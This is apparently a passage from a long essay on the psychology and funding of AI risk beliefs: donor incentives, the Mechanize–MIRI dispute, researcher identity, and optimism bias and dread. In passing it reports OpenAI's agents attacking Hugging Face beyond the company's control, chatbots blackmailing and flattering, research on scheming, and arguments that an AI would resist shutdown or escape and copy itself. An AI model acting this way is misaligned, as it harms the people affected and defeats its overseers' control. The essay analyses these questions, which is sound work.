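| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

These estimates are rough and count some money twice because funders also give to each other. The forecast for Coefficient looks too high. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, about half of that is for global health charities. For the forecast to be right, AI safety would have to get all the rest, leaving nothing for animal welfare or Coefficient's other causes.

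Coefficient asked for more donors to join the field in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published under its old name. It explained that its main donor isn't well placed to support some areas and organisations.

Donors' wealth also depends increasingly on AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The nonprofit will presumably have more to give away if Anthropic does well. The shares that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to charity were worth $112 billion at the launch price. The co-founders may choose causes other than AI safety, but 1 percent of that sum would be about twice what the bulletin's funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

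TNW argues that outside scrutiny of the AI labs increasingly depends on the labs' own valuations, so a fall in AI shares would cut funding for scrutiny just as the need for it grew. The need would grow if shares fell because a model had caused a disaster. But if they fell because the technology had disappointed investors, there would probably be less to guard against.

Someone whose gifts depend on Anthropic's share price can support research that makes its models safer, but has a reason not to support a campaign to shut the company down. If the field came to rely on such donors, it could become very worried about AI but too trusting of Anthropic. Personal ties could have the same effect. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), works at Anthropic and is married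 to its president. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

### From a grant to a belief

An organisation founded to prevent a danger loses its original purpose if its leaders stop believing in the danger. Suppose Nadia runs a charity that works to prevent an AI takeover and employs a dozen people. If she decided a takeover was practically impossible, she would have to lay them off or find the charity another purpose.

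Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says he has changed its mission twice and could do so again without losing his job. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who had been funding an attempt to build superhuman AI, that the institute might need to work on making such a system safe. In the early 2020s he decided that the technical work wouldn't be finished in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the world. So its donors can accept a new plan, but both times he had become more worried, and it is hard to know what they would do if he became less worried.

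Funders also affect who works in the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that American government agencies have little interest in AI safety research, so most organisations turn to donors who already fear advanced AI. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to apply to these donors.

There is less evidence that status goes to people with striking forecasts. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will wipe out humanity, began as an inside joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s and later became widely known. An estimate of 90 percent is more memorable than one of 3 percent, so it may bring its author more attention, though not necessarily more respect from colleagues.

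Dissent can have serious social consequences. Transformer describes a field whose members in the San Francisco area often work with, live with and date each other. For example, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, which started the evaluation group METR, and he is married to one of Coefficient's senior advisers on AI. A researcher who decides that the danger is exaggerated may disagree with her employer, her funder and her flatmates at once. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, which makes its criticism of these ties more credible.

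The main academic study of these habits is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They examined online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that the same activities build the field's community and produce its knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field. It draws on their account of how heavily the field relies on trust and reputation, and of the risk that everyone in it ends up thinking alike.

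Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student society, reads about superintelligence, finds related forums, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. Money hardly features in the story. Her beliefs change because of what she reads and whom she meets, possibly for good reasons. The study describes how such a community works but doesn't measure whether members' estimates of the danger rise after they join, or whether other academic fields are any less close-knit.

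Other evidence suggests the field is less uniform than it looks. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, who disagreed with the standard views more than the interviewers had expected. This sample is too small to show how common dissent is, but some insiders were evidently willing to express it.

A shared fear can also affect how researchers read their results. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of researchers who expect this behaviour may see it too readily, as scientists did 50 years ago when they thought they had taught apes language. The paper also takes the danger of scheming seriously, so there is little obvious motive for it to exaggerate this bias.

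### The dispute with Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI, a group that studies and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems trained by methods like today's will develop goals alien to ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

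Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly chatbots have been trained to seem friendly, which is little evidence of their real goals, but they count blackmail and flattery by chatbots as signs of alien drives, though people do these things too. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning could lead someone to suspect that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They call the method "more theology than science". They also reject the book's claim that humanity will get only one try, arguing that AI systems will probably pass through intermediate stages in which people can notice and fix problems.

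Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat bad behaviour as much stronger evidence than good behaviour, as long as they expect bad behaviour to be rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tests if it has alien goals and in 1 percent if it doesn't. One bad result then favours alien goals by a likelihood ratio of 5, while one good result is slight evidence against alien goals, with a ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. But good results add up, and fifty in a row would have a combined ratio of about 0.13 if the tests were independent.

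The argument that training produces friendly behaviour whatever the model's goals are implies that good results are almost equally likely whether or not those goals are good. This may well be true, but then everyday experience with friendly chatbots can't support either side. Defenders of the book's view also point out that people who feared AI made testable predictions that differed from those of people who thought human-level AI was impossible in our lifetimes. That is fair, but those predictions don't distinguish them from optimists who expected equally capable AI and a better outcome.

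An organisation that raises money to fight a danger would benefit if no result could disprove that danger. Mechanize's essay doesn't make this accusation, but readers soon brought up money when someone reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suspected Mechanize's founders of motivated reasoning because they profit from faster AI progress. Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and might lose its donors if the two men announced that the risk was tiny.

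Others replied that this was not much by AI industry standards. One estimated that a researcher on OpenAI's catastrophic risk team started at $310,000 to $460,000 plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. The same person estimated that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could presumably go back to industry.

The comparison makes it unlikely that Soares chose his beliefs to maximise his income, but people can still have a financial stake in their beliefs even if they could earn more elsewhere. That stake would matter most to someone who couldn't easily earn as much in another job, and readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky could. He said he had also received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind.

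Barnett accepted that he stood to gain far more than Yudkowsky. But he said he had been expressing doubts about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plans for a company, and that people's social groups influence them much more than money does. Yudkowsky can make the same defence, since he reached his core views around 2005. As with Amodei's early warnings, the dates suggest that neither man adopted his position for the money, though money may have influenced their views since.

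### Reasons to sound moderate

People in the safety field also have reasons to be less alarming, or at least less hostile to the labs. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* says that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's research fellows get full-time jobs there. A fellow who hopes for a job and the shares that come with it has a reason not to call the company reckless, but less reason to deny that AI is dangerous, because Anthropic recruits many people who think it is.

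Researchers outside the labs often need the labs' permission to do their work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that some researchers feel their work is less relevant if they can't study the newest models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside scientists spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit to which Coefficient had granted $36.6 million. OpenAI chose whom to invite, and an organisation that wants to be invited again has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

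Extreme claims can also damage a researcher's credibility. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion. Officials might react similarly to an adviser who told them that everyone was going to die, so an adviser who privately thinks this may talk about "serious risks" instead. At first this changes only what he says, but the debating experiments suggest that people can come to believe a position they keep defending.

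A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is a distraction can seek money from funders outside AI safety. According to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* (2025), ten foundations promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work on areas such as democracy, education and jobs. That is much less than the safety funders give, but enough to support many careers.

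These pressures needn't cancel out the ones towards alarm, because they affect different beliefs. The field could overestimate the danger of AI and still be too kind to the companies that build it.

### Selection or distortion?

Grantees may share their funder's fears because the funder chose people who already had them. A funder could test whether grants also distort beliefs by asking every applicant to estimate the risk, then asking again two years later. Suppose it ranks 200 applicants and pays the top 50. Those ranked 41 to 50 should be much like those ranked 51 to 60. If the first group's average estimate rose from 10 to 15 percent while the second group's stayed at 10, the grants, or something that came with them, probably caused the rise. Twenty people would be too few for a reliable result, so several funders would have to pool their records. Even a reliable difference might not show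 distortion, because the grantees might have learned something true from two years of full-time research. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Individual histories are harder to interpret. Berger told Smith that he was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI when he joined what is now Coefficient more than a decade ago, and that its early bets now look prescient. His opinion changed as he rose to the top of an organisation committed to those bets, as one would expect if the job had influenced him. But AI also advanced a great deal in those years, and many people with no connection to Coefficient became more worried too.

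People who leave can reveal views they hid while they depended on the field. The founders of Mechanize don't seem to have done this. One of them said in a video on Epoch's channel that human-level AI was 30 to 40 years away, so Epoch was willing to publicise an opinion that many of its supporters would have disliked.

The reaction to their departure was less tolerant. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash argued that research groups should be more careful about whom they hire, and predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money. (Another user said Epoch had received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy.) Critics replied that if a group hires only people who expect human-level AI soon, its forecasts will repeat what it already believed. casebash denied wanting that, and said he objected to people using knowledge gained at Epoch to speed up AI. But a rule against founding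 companies that do this would mostly deter people who think such companies are harmless, so it could still select staff by their beliefs.

How funders treat reassuring results may be the most useful evidence, and the clearest known case reflects well on Open Philanthropy. Its 2023 contest for essays that might change its views on AI received 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six winners, with prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. They included "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe".

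Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which skilled general forecasters were much less worried about AI than the specialists. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its own view. It had also recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended.

So Open Philanthropy was willing to reward people for disagreeing with it. But it had asked for disagreement, the judges didn't endorse every argument they rewarded, and the prizes came to $300,000, less than a thousandth of what Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025. A harder test would be whether an ordinary grantee who studies a danger and finds it smaller than expected is as likely to have their grant renewed as one who reports alarming results of similar quality. Even a lower renewal rate after reassuring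 results wouldn't necessarily show bias, because a funder may reasonably stop paying for research on a problem that turns out to be small.

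## Does professional identity explain scepticism about AI risk?

Most machine learning researchers have neither a grant to prevent AI catastrophe nor shares in a frontier lab, but accepting that the danger is real could still threaten how they see their work. Suppose Farid has spent 25 years designing learning algorithms and thinks of his field as a force for good. If he accepted that its success might kill everyone, he would have to rethink most of his adult life. People worried about AI risk often suspect that researchers like him dismiss the danger for this reason. They similarly suspect that academic critics who made their names by showing what AI can't do, or by exposing the harm it does now, may resist evidence that AI is becoming very capable.

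### How an identity could bend a belief

Psychologists call it "identity threat" when evidence reflects badly on a group that someone belongs to. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* (Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2015) studied how video game players reacted to research linking violent games to aggression. People who identified strongly as gamers were particularly likely to discredit that research in public. They also criticised its methods more than weakly identified gamers did, but only when the findings threatened gamers.

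When participants first affirmed the value of their group, strong identification as a gamer no longer predicted hostile comments. Affirming a group doesn't teach anyone about research methods, so the threat to the group probably caused much of the hostility, though strongly identified gamers may also have known more about games and so had better objections. However, the study measured what people posted, and someone can defend a group in public without being sure it is right.

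Commitment is more personal. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing division of a company if they had chosen that division themselves. The students' money was imaginary, but Farid has spent decades on his work and would lose more by admitting a mistake. A new doctoral student might identify with machine learning just as strongly but could still change subject fairly easily.

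A critic who argues that AI is limited is threatened by evidence that a model can do something he said it couldn't. He may object that the test was too easy or that the model had already seen the answers, and sometimes he will be right. His objection would be more suspicious if he had chosen the test himself and rejected it only after a model passed.

Critics of AI's present harms are in a different position, because more capable AI could make those harms worse too. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned AI researchers in a keynote speech that they were too focused on future risks. Someone can make that complaint without doubting that AI is powerful. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers are in denial about future risks.

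### What researchers told Field

The most direct data on these attitudes come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

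The identity hypothesis predicts a pattern like this, but so does selection, since people who think the danger is overstated rarely choose to work on it. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey. They made up only about 9 percent of the sample, or roughly ten people, and as few as seven may have answered these questions, since all their average scores are multiples of one-seventh. The difference between academia and industry could easily be due to chance. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

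Some of the other answers fit the identity hypothesis badly. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 17 percent thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and industry respondents agreed with this even less than safety researchers did. If researchers saw AI safety as an attack on their life's work, one would expect more resentment.

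Academics and people in industry were also much more doubtful than safety researchers that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29, compared with 3.57 for safety researchers. Professional pride should make people overrate their own methods, but doubting those methods can also be comfortable, because it implies that their work can't destroy the world.

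Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (3.4), while those who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). This looks like wishful thinking, but respondents could equally have wanted AGI soon because they already believed that people could turn it off.

### Why sceptics know less about AI safety

The least concerned respondents also knew least about AI safety. Field asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that very capable systems would seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, accused many commentators of not knowing the literature, and argued that an expert in a branch of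 AI isn't necessarily an expert in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a security expert.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), and the safety researchers may account for most of it. Suppose eight of the 86 respondents were safety researchers who scored two points higher than everyone else on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale (standard deviation about 1.35). Given the gap between their views and everyone else's, the correlation would be about −0.18 even if familiarity made no difference among the others.

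Knowing the vocabulary is also different from understanding the idea. Just over half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means, though most didn't know the term. Many didn't know specialised machine learning terms either. For example, 41% were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in advanced courses. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than others did, so a sceptic could make Yampolskiy's accusation against them.

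If Farid has never heard of instrumental convergence, he may be avoiding a painful subject, or nobody may have explained it to him. He may also have read enough about AI safety to decide that the rest wasn't worth his time, just as people can reasonably reject astrology without studying it in detail. If he has made a considered judgment, he should be able to say what is wrong with the main arguments. If he merely lacks exposure, hearing them should change his mind, if they are good. If he is avoiding them, he will probably look for reasons to dismiss whatever he hears.

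Field gave each respondent one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Field thinks people may have been defensive, but only 87 respondents got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, and each reading took less than five minutes. Some objections were also substantive. One reader complained that the text naively extended a trend on a graph, which is a reasonable concern in any profession.

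Longer conversations seem to have had more effect. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Gates presented them with the main arguments that AI could be dangerous, and they were split on whether these were valid. Those who disagreed often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal.

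Five or six months later, 51 percent of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This suggests that many of them had seen little of the arguments before and weren't determined to avoid them. But the sample probably makes the profession look more open to the arguments than it is. Gates's invitations didn't mention AI safety, but few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly researchers. They may also have been too polite to say that the conversation had made no difference.

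The researchers' commitment showed more clearly in what they wanted to work on. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might do alignment research, 13 were potentially interested. The others often said that they had different priorities and skills, or that it wasn't their problem. Someone could give any of these reasons and still think the danger is real.

### Two researchers who changed their minds

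Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did as much as anyone to create modern machine learning, and both began warning in 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explains why he hadn't done so earlier. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019, and understood its argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI. But he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

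Ignorance of the arguments can't explain Bengio's calm in those years, but he had technical reasons for it. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would benefit greatly before then, and that nobody could design safeguards for systems so unlike the existing ones. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. He had a personal stake in finding them, because he had argued in his papers that such systems lacked ingredients needed for deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he later revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

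Bengio thinks self-image played a part. He writes that researchers want to believe they are doing good, so it is human nature for them to brush aside the thought that their work could be very destructive. He told TIME that realising this about his own work was very challenging psychologically. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had already known some of the safety arguments but took them seriously only when he thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

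His memory of his own motives is weaker evidence than the order of events. Once he believed in the danger, he needed to explain why he had missed it, and self-deception may have seemed a better explanation than it was. But he was just as invested in his field in 2019 as in 2023, and it was mainly the models' performance that changed in between. His professional identity may have delayed his change of mind, but it didn't prevent it once he had evidence that undermined his forecast.

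Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He worries partly because digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio explains that speech carries about 39 bits per second, while computers can exchange information many orders of magnitude faster, so a system that matched human intelligence would quickly surpass it.

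Hinton and Bengio both made a sacrifice, though a smaller one than a younger researcher would have made. Hinton left Google at 75, and neither man needed another promotion. Bengio has since acquired a new professional identity. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer kinds of AI, with support from Coefficient Giving and other funders. According to Fortune (2026), his optimism has risen "by a big margin" because his latest research points to a technical solution. He can therefore still become less worried in public, though his reason is a convenient one because it favours his own research.

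Famous conversions also tell us little about other researchers, because nobody makes news by remaining sceptical. The AI Impacts surveys are more representative, and their median estimate of the danger was the same in 2023 as in 2022, although ChatGPT had appeared in between. So the evidence that changed Bengio's mind doesn't seem to have changed the typical researcher's, at least at first. The median was higher in the 2024 round, but a change in who replied may explain some of the increase.

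### Sceptics with technical reasons

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for much the same work. All three had equal reason to be proud of it, so identity alone can't explain why two of them became alarmed and LeCun didn't. According to GZERO Media, Bengio thinks that people exaggerate the divide and that he and LeCun differ over the timeframe of the risk.

LeCun argues that systems trained mainly to predict text lack a good understanding of the physical world and can't plan reliably, so human-level AI will need a different design. He also thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, but engineers can choose a machine's goals and build in limits. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving real designs, and thinks they can't do much of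 this before the designs exist.

Many researchers have shared the first of these views. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has improved a great deal since the survey, so it is stronger evidence that LeCun's opinion was respectable than that it was correct.

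In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers several arguments like these. He points out that an AI wouldn't need a human-like desire for power to resist being turned off, because staying on would help it achieve almost any other goal. He also doubts that anyone can write a complete list of what a machine must not do, since companies' lawyers find loopholes in laws and a more intelligent system would presumably find more. He objects to waiting until the designs exist because laws and treaties take years to put in place and nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

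Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different objection. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that a capable model has little effect until organisations learn to use it, and that organisations are slow to hand over important decisions, especially where mistakes can kill. In their view, the danger depends on how much power people give a system, and people can limit that power through audits, monitoring and restricted access. They also argue that a system that badly misinterpreted simple instructions would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone put it in charge of anything important.

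The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face counts against this argument, because the company evidently lost control of a system that had not yet proved trustworthy. But the attack was far from a catastrophe, and outsiders could investigate it, much as one would expect if AI were a normal technology whose failures people learn from.

LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor have reputations at stake too. LeCun promotes an alternative design for AI, and the other two, both at Princeton, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. That might affect which evidence they notice, but readers can assess most of their reasons for scepticism without knowing about their careers.

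### Does distance from the technology matter?

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) draws on research into the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. Engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them, and were less sure of them than officials who believed in the programme and only used the figures. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons were also doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident officials sit in a trough between these two more doubtful groups. MacKenzie argues that this complicates the common assumption that people trust a technology more the better they know it.

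The shuttle programme only partly fits MacKenzie's account. Working engineers were much less confident than NASA's managers, as MacKenzie would expect. But engineers at the company that made the main engines, who were closest to the engines, were far more optimistic about them than NASA's engineers were. Loyalty or a financial stake may outweigh the doubts that come with detailed knowledge.

It is hard to say who is nearest to AI. Field's safety researchers are nearest if that means trying to understand and control models, and their alarm fits the trough. But if it means building AI products, the nearest are the industry respondents, who worried least. A critic could choose whichever definition suited their argument. The survey also measured how much people agreed with a statement, not how certain they were. Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and LeCun, who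 puts it near zero, are both very certain even though they are AI researchers.

The trough may be more useful for judging claims about existing models than claims about superintelligence. Someone who has trained a model and watched its test scores change with the wording of a question has good reason to distrust claims that it can replace scientists or that it is safe. But everyone is at a distance from superintelligence, because no one has built it. Experience with current systems helps only to the extent that future systems resemble them, and much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether they will.

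### What identity adds

Differences in knowledge and argument explain a good deal of scepticism about AI risk. If someone thinks human-level AI is 80 years away, or that people will keep control of it, that belief is enough to explain their lack of alarm. Identity probably has more influence on how soon researchers examine the question and how hard they look for flaws in alarming evidence. For most of them, it is likely to cause a delay or a modest bias, since so many have accepted that the danger deserves concern. The effect could be much larger for a few people who have publicly staked their reputations on one answer.

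Nobody has measured this directly. Researchers could adapt the gaming study by asking a random half of a group of machine learning experts to write about the good their field has done. All the experts would then read the same two arguments that AI is dangerous, one strong and one weak. If identity threat drives scepticism, those who wrote about their field should find fewer faults in the strong argument than the others do. They should still reject the weak argument, because otherwise the exercise may only have made them more agreeable.

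## Which emotions favour belief in AI catastrophe, and which favour dismissal?

Farid, the imaginary machine learning researcher, might dismiss the danger of AI to protect his pride in his field. People can also dismiss it simply because the thought of everyone dying is unbearable, even if they have no career at stake. Other emotions, such as dread or a longing for purpose, may make the danger seem larger. Psychologists have mostly studied these emotions in contexts other than AI, so nearly every application to AI catastrophe is conjecture.

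### Learning less from bad news

Optimism bias is the tendency to underestimate the chance of bad events and overestimate the chance of good ones. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues think it arises because people learn less from bad news than from good. In their experiments, people estimate their own chance of a misfortune such as card fraud, find out how often it happens to people like them, and then estimate their chance again. According to Garrett and Sharot's *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023), people's estimates typically move further when the true figure is lower than they expected than when it is higher. If people treated news about AI this way, a reassuring test result would change their minds more than an alarming one.

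Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this method can make unbiased people look optimistic. Suppose Maya thinks that 40 percent of people will get a certain illness, but puts her own risk at 20 percent because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the true figure is 30 percent. A researcher using this method will count this as bad news because 30 percent is higher than her estimate of her own risk. But the illness is rarer than Maya thought, so if she gives her family history the same weight as before, that estimate should fall to about 14 percent. To the researcher, she would seem to have become more optimistic after bad news.

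The opposite mistake can happen with people who rate their risk above average, but the two mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. When a few people carry most of the risk, most people's risk is below average.

Shah and colleagues predicted that the same flaw would make people look pessimistic about rare good events, and according to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* they found this. Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) that people learn more from good news about both kinds of event. A later paper by some of the critics reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, which wishful thinking could not explain. Garrett and Sharot tested 100 people on neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent, and found no asymmetry. They also say the critics' own data don't support the claim. That seems too strong, because in the pooled data one of the four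 analyses Garrett and Sharot list found the asymmetry and the other three narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Even if Sharot is right about optimistic update bias, it may not extend to AI catastrophe. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), she and Garrett found a robust asymmetry in people's estimates of their own risks, but prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry in their estimates of risks to the whole population. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be both a personal risk and a population risk, so people could not reassure themselves that it would happen only to others.

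### Judging a threat less likely

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) avoided this statistical problem by varying which answer was frightening. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for a fraction of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock, and in others a right tilt did. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and their answers had no effect on the shocks, so the only possible benefit of a wishful answer was to make the next few seconds less unpleasant. They were right 72.3 percent of the time when the pattern was harmless and 68.6 percent of the time when it was threatening.

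Three more experiments threatened people with losing money instead. Across all four experiments, the 1,114 participants correctly identified 78.1 percent of harmless patterns and 69.8 percent of threatening ones. This is a real but modest bias. If both kinds of pattern appeared equally often, people with these scores would report the harmless one about 54 percent of the time.

Clear evidence reduced the bias. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns but only about 2.5 points for the others. Money helped much less. Raising the reward for a correct answer from £0.10 to £8 made no difference when people saw only a brief flash. In another experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, a larger reward reduced the bias, but only among people who sometimes counted the dots. So wanting to be right seems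 to have helped when it led people to get better evidence.

A larger threat didn't clearly increase the bias either. People were more anxious about losing £5 than £0.10, but their wishful thinking was about the same. So the fact that extinction is far worse than an electric shock doesn't necessarily mean that people deceive themselves about it much more.

Like the participants in these experiments, most people face ambiguous evidence about AI catastrophe and can do little to prevent it. But the participants were waiting a few seconds for something they knew might happen, whereas superintelligence may be years away. Engelmann and colleagues also warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on context. They didn't test whether people see a threat more clearly when they can do something about it, such as when a lab employee could delay a dangerous release.

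Some participants consistently erred in the other direction and saw threats that weren't there. People who said they usually expect the worst tended to show less wishful thinking, though the relationship was weak. A person like this might overestimate the danger of AI to avoid being caught by surprise.

### Hope for cures and a longer life

Many people hope that AI will cure diseases. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggested that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and perhaps double the human lifespan. Someone who is old or seriously ill has a motive to believe that AI will be safe.

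However, people can be eager for AI without underestimating its danger. Suppose Elena is 75 and has a disease that will kill her within two years. She thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of curing her. She might want someone to build it as soon as possible without deceiving herself about the risk, though this may be unfair to everyone else. To show that hope distorts beliefs, researchers would have to find that people like Elena give lower estimates of the danger than healthy people who know as much about AI.

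The experimental evidence for this kind of hopeful bias is weaker than for bias caused by a threat. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same payments to some participants as possible losses and to others as possible gains. Participants told about losses were about 14 percentage points more accurate when the pattern was harmless. Those told about gains showed no wishful thinking and were slightly too pessimistic. But Elena may think of a cure as a way to avoid a loss, so it isn't clear which result applies to her.

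Many people who warn about AI share this hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky originally set out to build superhuman AI and has long argued that people should live much longer than they do. His warnings go against that wish, though not necessarily against his other motives.

### Dread and vivid stories

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained why people fear some hazards much more than death statistics would suggest. People tend to see a hazard as riskier if they dread it, as they often do when it is uncontrollable, involuntary and could kill many people at once. They also tend to see unfamiliar hazards as riskier, especially those that are new, invisible or slow to take effect. Nuclear power has all these features. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts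 on risk ranked it 20th.

AI catastrophe fits this description at least as well as nuclear power does, so one would expect people to find it terrifying. Yet in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines, people were much more concerned about the harm AI does now than about catastrophe. Dread doesn't show that a fear is exaggerated. Experts on nuclear power could consult records of past deaths, but there are no such records for superintelligence. Slovic thought the public had legitimate concerns that death counts leave out, such as whether people had agreed to run the risk.

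The severity of an outcome may also make it seem more likely. In 2009 Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn found that people who saw the same evidence about an outcome's frequency rated it more likely when its consequences were worse. This seems to conflict with the shock experiments. A possible explanation is that underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people estimate high when their estimate might affect what they do. The people facing shocks couldn't protect themselves, so they had less to gain from a high estimate.

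Detailed stories can mislead people too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1980s that even professional forecasters thought a specific chain of events more likely than its final step alone, although adding events to a prediction can't make it more likely. Similarly, a scenario in which an AI escapes, copies itself, and builds a weapon may seem more likely than the bare claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

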